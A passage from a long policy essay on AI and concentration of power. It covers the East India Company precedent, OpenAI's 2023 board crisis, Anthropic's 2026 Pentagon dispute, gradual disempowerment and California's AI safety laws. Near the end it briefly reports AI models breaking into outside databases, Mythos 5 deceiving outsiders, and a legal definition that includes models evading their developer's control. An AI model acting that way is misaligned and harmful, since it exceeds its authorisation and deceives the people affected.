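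### The power that people already have

Critics of the AI industry object instead that this work treats today's concentration of power as a prelude to the real problem. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, argues that the companies are already deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people they could harm. On this view, the tyranny has already begun, without a coup. O'Sullivan would add that stories about a future catastrophe have often helped the companies present themselves as the only ones who can prevent it.

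Taken literally, the complaint is unfair to writers on extreme concentration. Hadshar calls existing concentration a problem in its own right, and Stead and Hobbs say that repressive regimes and severe inequality already cause harm and death. Hadshar focuses on the future partly because so few others do. Many people in government, universities and campaign groups work on ordinary abuses of power. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen working on the AI-driven version, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, as of September 2025.

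The complaint applies more strongly to how such work measures success. In nonplus's estimate, a world run by 24 people counts as a catastrophe, but not one run by a party committee of 200. Any estimate needs a cut-off, but someone living under the committee would see little difference. The 23 per cent therefore leaves out a great deal of less extreme domination, including most kinds that have ever existed.

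The future danger also depends on who has power now. Both of nonplus's largest routes begin with someone who already holds high office, and the alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company requires a company powerful enough to be a useful ally. Courts that can overrule a president and markets that no single company dominates are useful today, and they would also make it harder for a would-be dictator to seize power. Measures aimed only at the final stage, such as audits for secret loyalties, will not help much if the people who order the audits are planning the coup.

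## Companies and states: the East India Company, OpenAI's board and the Pentagon dispute

In nonplus's estimate, company leaders account for a fairly small share of the danger, because their home governments can probably stop them. There is some historical evidence on whether governments can do this, and the usual precedent is the English East India Company, a trading firm that came to rule much of India with its own army.

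### From trading company to government

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mostly bought textiles and spices, operating from fortified trading posts. Its first major conquest was Bengal, among the richest provinces of the Mughal Empire. On 23 June 1757, at Plassey, Robert Clive led about 3,100 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the nawab, Bengal's ruler. But Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the nawab's army, had secretly agreed to hold back, and Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. The Company made Mir Jafar nawab. Clive took £234,000 for himself, according to the historian William Dalrymple. As in Mexico, a small foreign force had joined one side of a local conflict and gained power over both.

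In October 1764 the East India Company defeated the Mughal emperor and two allied rulers at Buxar. In August 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where 20 to 30 million people lived, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The grant probably mattered more than the victory at Buxar, because the Company could now use Indian taxes to pay soldiers and buy goods for export. Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that by 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and was twice the size of Britain's.

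Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, and the Company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the people had died, which would be roughly 10 million, but the historian Rajat Datta estimates about 1.2 million. Hastings also reported that revenue in 1771 was higher than before the famine because collectors had kept it up by force. The Company answered to shareholders in London, and nobody in Bengal had the power to dismiss it.

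Parliament stepped in when the Company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a loan. Members of Parliament were hardly impartial, since about 40 per cent of them were shareholders, according to Dalrymple's figures, quoted in Common Dreams. They lent the Company £1.4 million but attached conditions, which later laws extended.

| Law | What it did |
|---|---|
| **Regulating Act, 1773** | Set up a governor-general and council to run Bengal and oversee the Company's other territories, and provided for a supreme court in Calcutta |
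| **India Act, 1784** | Gave a government Board of Control authority over the Company's civil, military and tax business |
| **Charter Acts, 1813 and 1833** | Ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, then its trading altogether |
| **Government of India Act, 1858** | Transferred its territories and powers to the Crown |

Britain did regain control, but Crown rule began only in 1858, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 and 101 years after Plassey. Supervision did not restrain the Company either. The 1784 act declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's honour, yet the Company went on to defeat Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs. By 1858 it governed about 750,000 square miles.

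This history gives different answers for different governments. The Company's home government eventually brought it under control, whereas the government of Bengal never did.

### The "AI Raj"

Allison Stanger, an American political scientist, applied this history to technology companies in *The AI Raj*, a 2025 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where Stanger is a faculty associate, summarises the argument as a faster repeat of past colonisation. According to the extracts in (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom*, Stanger thinks companies take on public functions step by step, with each gain in efficiency justifying the next transfer of authority. The main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in early 2025. It began with access to federal payment systems, supposedly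 to find waste. Within weeks, reports said its staff could alter government databases, including Social Security records.

Stanger expects the change to take three forms and illustrates them with Meta's hold over information, the satellite internet service Starlink, and a cryptocurrency firm connected to the Trump family. None of these examples is mainly an AI developer, so they have less to do with AI than the essay's title suggests.

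Starlink is the best of these examples. In September 2022 Musk, a private citizen, refused a Ukrainian request to extend its coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His refusal limited what Ukraine's army could do in the war, and the army had no comparable service to turn to.

DOGE fits the comparison less well. It was part of the government, created by President Trump's executive order, and Musk had whatever authority the president gave him. When the two fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. A nawab of Bengal could not have made such a threat against the Company after 1765, because the Company had the soldiers and collected the taxes.

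AI companies have no territory, army or power to tax. Their offices and many of their data centres are within reach of their home country's courts and police, whereas the Company's officials in Calcutta were about six months from London by letter. The Company was also less purely commercial at the start than Stanger suggests. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that it acted as a kind of government long before Plassey, making laws and administering justice under its charters. On this account, the Crown deliberately gave the Company many public powers, so it did not lose them all without noticing.

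The larger problem with the comparison is that Indians did not become free when Parliament brought the Company under control, because they could not vote for Parliament. "The Raj" usually means the period of Crown rule, from 1858 to 1947, so Stanger's title refers to what came after the state had taken the Company's power away. Slobodian notes in The Ideas Letter that historians mostly regard rule by companies as a stage that state empires superseded. Stanger wants democracies to reclaim critical infrastructure, which would help their voters but might do little for people abroad who depend on the same systems.

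Countries that use AI but do not build it are closer to Bengal's position than to Britain's. StratNews Global's *India’s Second Colonization* takes up Stanger's argument from the position of such a country and warns that foreign control of India's information, digital infrastructure and money could erode its sovereignty from within. India can block a foreign service, as it did with TikTok in 2020, so its loss of sovereignty would be less complete than Bengal's in 1765. But blocking a service does more damage once hospitals, banks and ministries rely on it.

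### Five days at OpenAI

A company might also be restrained from inside, and OpenAI's founders designed it to be. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. *The New Colonialism*, Washington Socialist's review of Karen Hao's book, says it was meant to be a check on corporate power and rogue AI. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm, which limited investors' returns, to raise money for large models. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge and owed its duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors.

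On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no details. Microsoft, the main investor, had almost no warning. It offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

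Altman's dismissal showed that a board's legal right to remove a leader is a weak check when the staff and the money will follow him. It does not show that the board was right to dismiss him. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

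OpenAI's leader needed his staff, and they used their power to bring him back. Employees restrain a leader only when they object to what he is doing. This complicates a hope found throughout the work on coups, that leaders who need other people's cooperation cannot go too far.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model on safety grounds.

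On paper, the power that failed in 2023 survives. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. State oversight, which OpenAI did not design, may be the stronger check. OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, and they obtained commitments on safety and on the foundation's control before they agreed. Parliament had similar leverage over the East India Company in 1773, because the Company needed a loan and depended on a charter that Parliament could decline to renew.

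### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Atlantic's essay also claimed that Silicon Valley's influence "easily exceeds" Washington's. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic tested this in public.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in the autumn of 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about citizens. The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government should set the limits, and that no supplier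 should have a veto.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

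Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. In early March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

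Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, San Francisco (27 August) | Appeals court, Washington (25 September) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can be a risk under the law** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
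| **Anthropic's control over Claude** | None once the Pentagon has installed a model | Continuing, because Anthropic trains each new version |
| **Fair procedure** | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| **Result** | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco judge's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter under the broader law, so Anthropic could be a risk even if its intentions were noble.

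The courts disagree about the government's motive. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, relied on what officials did at the time. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the under secretary who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April several agencies were using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, or preparing to use it. Lin thought nobody would treat a suspected saboteur this way.

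The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Lin had considered much the same evidence and found it weak. In her account, the refusals at one health agency happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

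As of December 2026, the designation under the broader law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. But Lin's ruling struck down the other designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case. They had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

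### Two fears from one dispute

People who fear company power can find support in this case. Anthropic decides how Claude behaves, and buyers cannot fully inspect the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The under secretary also said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that officials phone it in real time for permission to exceed its limits. If that is accurate, the proposal would have given an unelected company a say in urgent military decisions.

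But the veto was weak. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or shut down a model after delivery. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. A refusal gives a company power over a government only if the government can't buy something similar elsewhere. The Pentagon largely could in 2026, unlike the Ukrainian army in 2022.

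The case more strongly supports the fear of state power over companies. The ultimatum was already interference by Pettit's definition, because it attached a penalty to one of Anthropic's options. The penalty was much larger than the loss of a contract, which the government was free to end anyway. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, likewise complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain. Anthropic goes further in its petition, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing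 on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The phrase "virtually unchecked" comes from a litigant and overstates the government's power. Anthropic has challenged the government's decisions in two courts, won in one, and may still win in the other. The April order that left the designation in force during the case is a better reason for concern. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. Courts tend to defer to governments in wartime, when governments are also most likely to make such demands.

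The two excluded uses, mass surveillance and weapons that need no human operator, are among the tools that could free a ruler from depending on other people, so a company that withholds them acts as a check on the state. That check is unreliable because it depends on the views of a few executives, whom citizens cannot remove, and fails as soon as one capable competitor agrees to supply them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but their employers remained free to sell to the Pentagon. Citizens who want those limits to last would need them in law, where neither Amodei nor Hegseth could waive them.

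### Who holds the decisive asset

Anthropic's weak position came partly from competition between developers. Further down the supply chain there is much less of it. Stead and Hobbs give these figures:

| Asset | Main holder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **AI chips, by value of sales** | Nvidia | 83% (first quarter of 2026) |
| **Manufacture of the most advanced chips** | TSMC, in Taiwan | About 90% |
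| **Computing capacity for AI** | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Over two-thirds between them |

None of these high shares amounts to control over AI as a whole. Nvidia depends on TSMC to make the chips it designs. TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and TSMC's most advanced factories are mostly in Taiwan, which China claims. The three firms with the most computing capacity compete with one another for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity, so even a developer with the world's best model relies on suppliers that could refuse to serve it.

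Concentration of this kind makes companies easier for some governments to control. The United States has been able to restrict exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 because only a handful of firms make them, and all of those firms need American technology or customers. The same concentration makes a country with no such firms dependent on both the companies and the US government.

Governments can also depend on companies. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology firms protect themselves by locking in customers and by tying their future to national dominance and government investment. A government that has staked its economy on a few firms may hesitate to discipline them, however much legal power it has. Parliament similarly feared in 1773 that the Company's collapse would damage public finances, so it rescued the Company and regulated it in the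 same year.

Competition protects the public less if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Anthropic's Mythos model was at first available only inside the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access.

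Keeping a powerful new model internal for a time can be a reasonable precaution, and in this case Anthropic told the government about it. But until a company releases such a model, customers and rivals cannot tell how large its lead is, and a government may learn only what the company chooses to disclose.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before the military uses it, but they can test only the models that Anthropic delivers. The British government had a similar problem overseeing the East India Company, because even the Company's directors in London often did not know what their employees in Bengal were doing. In 1772, fifteen years after the Battle of Plassey, Parliament set up two committees to question witnesses and examine the Company's books.

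## Gradual disempowerment: loss of influence without a conqueror

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence over society even if nobody, human or machine, set out to take it. In their scenario, companies, officials and voters make choices that each seem sensible, and AI ends up doing most of the work that used to give people a say. This differs from an AI-enabled coup, which involves a plot, and from the dispute over Claude, in which the Pentagon and Anthropic both knew what they wanted to control.

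Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them. *Position*, the version of the argument presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, gives voting and consumer choice as examples. Institutions also serve people because they need people to function. A factory closes if nobody will work there, and a government falls if its soldiers go home. Nobody designed this second protection, and no law guarantees it. AI that replaces workers and soldiers would remove it.

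### The economy, culture and the state

Most people's spending money comes from wages, so companies make what workers want to buy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. AI that could do nearly all tasks would leave people little other work to move to. A company that kept slower and more expensive human managers would lose business to one that replaced them, so even a director who disliked the change would have a reason to make it. Output could keep growing while less and less of it went to meet human needs.

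Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote most of the books, made most of the films and kept many people company, an idea could spread even if it ruined its believers.

The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what the existing law is, which laws to pass and how to write them. Politicians would still sign the laws but would understand less and less of them.

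People have usually dealt with problems in one of these areas by using their power in another. Factory workers who could not bargain individually with their employers went on strike, read newspapers that took their side, and voted for parties that changed the law. Under the conditions Kulveit and colleagues describe, all of these sources of power would weaken together. Strikes would lose their force. AI companies could use their wealth to influence public opinion and policy, and favourable policy would then bring them more wealth.

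### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes are the clearest example. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent, and AI doubles its national income while replacing most workers. The figures are invented and only illustrate how the incentive changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Wages** | 60 | 10 |
| **Profits** | 40 | 190 |
| **Tax on wages** | 18 | 3 |
| **Tax on profits** | 8 | 38 |
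| **Total revenue** | 26 | 41 |
| **Tax on wages lost if wages fall by a quarter** | 4.5 (17% of revenue) | 0.75 (2% of revenue) |

The second government is much richer and could afford to treat everybody well. But it could also let schools and hospitals decay until workers earned a quarter less, and still lose little revenue. It would worry much more if the companies that pay 38 of its 41 units threatened to leave.

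Governments also listen to people for reasons other than taxes. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the paper and knows of no good solution to the problem, but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. David Duvenaud, who wrote the paper with Kulveit, argues more broadly that countries educated their citizens and gave them political power because this produced stronger economies and better armies. Pensioners' influence is consistent with this argument, because they vote under systems that took shape when states needed workers and soldiers.

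### What oil states can tell us

Governments that rely on oil revenue already get much of their money without taxing wages. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, using data from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested that oil lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force.

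Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. They followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their countries' oil in the 1970s. They found that oil wealth made a move to democracy less likely from about 1980.

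If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. Taxing AI companies heavily to support the unemployed would make the state more like an oil state. People without wages would still need an income, so this is not a decisive objection to such taxes, but it is a reason to give those people a legal claim to the money instead of letting the government decide how much they get.

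The evidence comes mostly from autocracies that stayed autocratic, so it is a weaker guide to established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. But Norwegians still work, pay tax on their wages and serve in the army, so Norway's example does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens for any of these things.

Qatar's example suggests that being needed does not always bring influence. Foreign workers make up the great majority of its population and do most of its work, but they have far less say in how the country is run than its citizens do. The citizens receive generous benefits but don't have much say either. Slaves were also essential to their masters without gaining much influence from it. People gain power from their work only if they can withhold it, so Kulveit and colleagues' explanation has to include rights to organise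 and refuse work as well as economic need.

### Could owners and voters keep control?

The most detailed objections come from Tom Davidson, who also worked on the main report on AI-enabled coups. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some of them will still own companies, land and computers. He argues that all income goes to these human owners if AI systems earn nothing, and that governments can tax anything AI systems earn. AI may produce most culture, but he argues that people with money will still choose what to consume, and others will copy those who are visibly doing well.

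Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Another defender of the argument added that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Kulveit also thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example is that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate, and even what Elon Musk thinks. This shows that wealth does not protect a person from other people's ideas, but Musk has remained very powerful, and the example does not show that AI would push everyone toward ideas that make them lose power.

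Davidson's other main objection is that aligned AI could represent people's interests. Everyone might have a truthful AI adviser that warned them when they were losing influence and helped them resist. He thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand decisions to AI that was wiser and better motivated than we are. Pettit would reply that good decisions are not enough if people could no longer take the power back.

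Kulveit responds by asking whose interests the AI would be aligned with. A system that does what its developer wants may do nothing for anyone else, and a ministry's system might serve the ministry as an institution rather than the minister or the public. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant helped one person in a simple grid world shared with a bystander. When a capable assistant that could intervene directly worked out its user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost influence over the surroundings in 96 per cent of the layouts, compared with 27 per cent when the assistant tried to increase its user's options instead. A grid world is much simpler than a society, but the result shows that an assistant can harm others by serving its user well, and that the harm depends on how designers define "serving".

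This answer explains how most people could lose influence better than it explains how everyone could. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be pushed aside when their advisers could tell them it was happening. He guesses that a world where AI is aligned but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

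Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people run such organisations. He compares these people with the British king, who can't spend the taxes that officials still collect in his name. One reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British monarchs gave up their powers partly because they knew this. The history looks more like a few violent takeovers followed by surrender than a gradual loss of power.

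Davidson's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. OpenAI's human staff overrode its board in 2023, but AI staff that obeyed whoever had legal authority would have strengthened that authority. Still, it would matter little to most people whether a few dozen others had kept their power.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe rather than a long but temporary setback. Davidson replies that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help.

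Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička instead expects people to see what is happening, disagree about it, organise and fight, which might make the process branch or reverse. That makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict.

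The argument that the loss of influence would be permanent depends on people acting too late. They can strike, vote and refuse orders while employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers, but these methods may no longer work by the time the harm is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that people might wait, because growth could hide the damage and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. They give much less reason to think that almost every country would wait too long.

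### What the evidence of 2026 can show

Some of the first direct evidence is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting people's view of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Asking for advice did not count by itself. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, and if people like answers that weaken their judgement, the market will not correct the problem. These conversations cannot show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments.

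The most quoted figure for the economy is labour's share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming, it was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives its peak as 66.2 per cent, in late 1960. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent. Main Street Independent (2026) reports that the year as a whole is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

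These figures fit the argument but are weak evidence for it. Labour's share of US income began falling long before modern AI. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dates the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the record low largely to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. Using figures up to the first quarter of 2026, the economic data company Haver Analytics said of an AI-driven decline that "it hasn't happened yet".

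AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in houses and factories, which employs far more people for the same money. The lower demand for workers would hold down wages.

A smaller share does not mean lower pay either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that, after inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent over the year. The share has fallen by about a fifth of a percentage point a year since its 1960 peak, and at that pace it would take more than 250 years to reach zero. The argument therefore depends on a much faster future fall, which past figures cannot confirm or rule out.

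Labour's share also measures income, not influence. Better evidence would be a government that cut spending on its people's health and education as its revenue came to depend less on their work. Still, the decline bears on Davidson's hope that people will respond to gradual problems as they appear, because economists have watched it for two decades and no American government has reversed it.

### Closer to the critics than to Cortés

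The gradual disempowerment argument has more in common with the critics' account of corporate power than with the story of a machine conqueror. The harm it describes comes through markets, media and public administration and does not depend on AI wanting to rule, so Thorstad's doubts about machine motives hardly affect the argument. O'Sullivan, Hao and Bahrami could accept most of it.

Hadshar's version comes closest to theirs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but where parties choose their candidates using biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and a small group decides everything else. In Pettit's sense, that group dominates the citizens even if they are comfortable and the group never planned to gain that power.

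Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe a point at which the small group has lost control too. Nobody would then be dominating anyone in Pettit's sense, unless the AI systems or the institutions they ran counted as agents aware of their power. The critics would probably not accept this account, because they argue that identifiable people profit and should answer for it. Describing everyone as a victim of competition can excuse the executives who chose to compete.

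They also disagree about what AI will be able to do. O'Sullivan's criticism applies to warehouse software that exists now and would still hold if AI never improved. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace most people at most work, including governing, though it does not require superintelligence.

The remedies differ as well. The public ownership of computing that O'Sullivan favours would take power from a few companies, but the state could then fund itself from AI revenue without needing its citizens' work, as oil states have done since the 1970s. Breaking up the companies would avoid that, but more competition might put more pressure on each one to replace its staff with AI.

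## What each framing has produced in law and policy

Most of these remedies are still proposals, but over the past few years governments have made, vetoed, postponed and repealed enough AI rules to show how lawmakers respond to each description of the danger. Fear of catastrophe has led mostly to duties for the developers of the largest models. Concern about the harm AI does now has led to rules for particular uses, such as hiring and policing. The fear that a few people could gain extreme power has led to very little law that specifically addresses it.

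### Two bills in California

The fear of catastrophe led most clearly to Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft it. As Bareis and colleagues point out, the bill referred to AI models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and to modified versions that cost another $10 million. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the attorney general could have held developers liable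 for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a small, specialised model could be as dangerous as an expensive one, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics feared that a fixed threshold would become obsolete, because it might catch routine work as computing became cheaper and miss smaller models made dangerous by more efficient training.

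Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rejected the idea that it dealt with imaginary dangers. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to do things like shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that large models could make this easier.

After Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, he convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which is much milder than the first.

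| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | At least $100 million and 10^26 operations to train | More than 10^26 operations to train |
| **Companies** | Any that did business in California | Most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| **Main duties** | Safeguards, safety plans, ability to shut models down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents |
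| **Enforcement** | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **Oversight** | A new Board of Frontier Models | Reports to the existing Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 uses the same threshold of computing power and also applies regardless of how a model is used, so Newsom's central objection to the first bill applies to it too. He nevertheless called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The bill imposes lighter duties, which weakens his complaint that the first bill applied strict standards to basic functions. But his change of mind suggests that liability and cost to the industry mattered at least as much as the threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies.

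Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk and must keep to it, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller companies that train models above the law's threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

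The law sets a fairly low threshold for catastrophe, one that an AI model could meet without being superintelligent. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on carrying out the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that risks which were hypothetical when it passed are now documented, including models that broke into outside databases.

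Yet the law, in force since January, probably did not require Anthropic to report its 2026 break-ins. An incident is reportable only if it causes death or injury, causes catastrophic harm, or involves a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls. As far as anyone has reported, Mythos 5 deceived outsiders, not its developer. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly anyway, but another company could have kept quiet. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

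New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois's law also requires large developers to pay for independent audits, which advocates had failed to get into the other two. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard.

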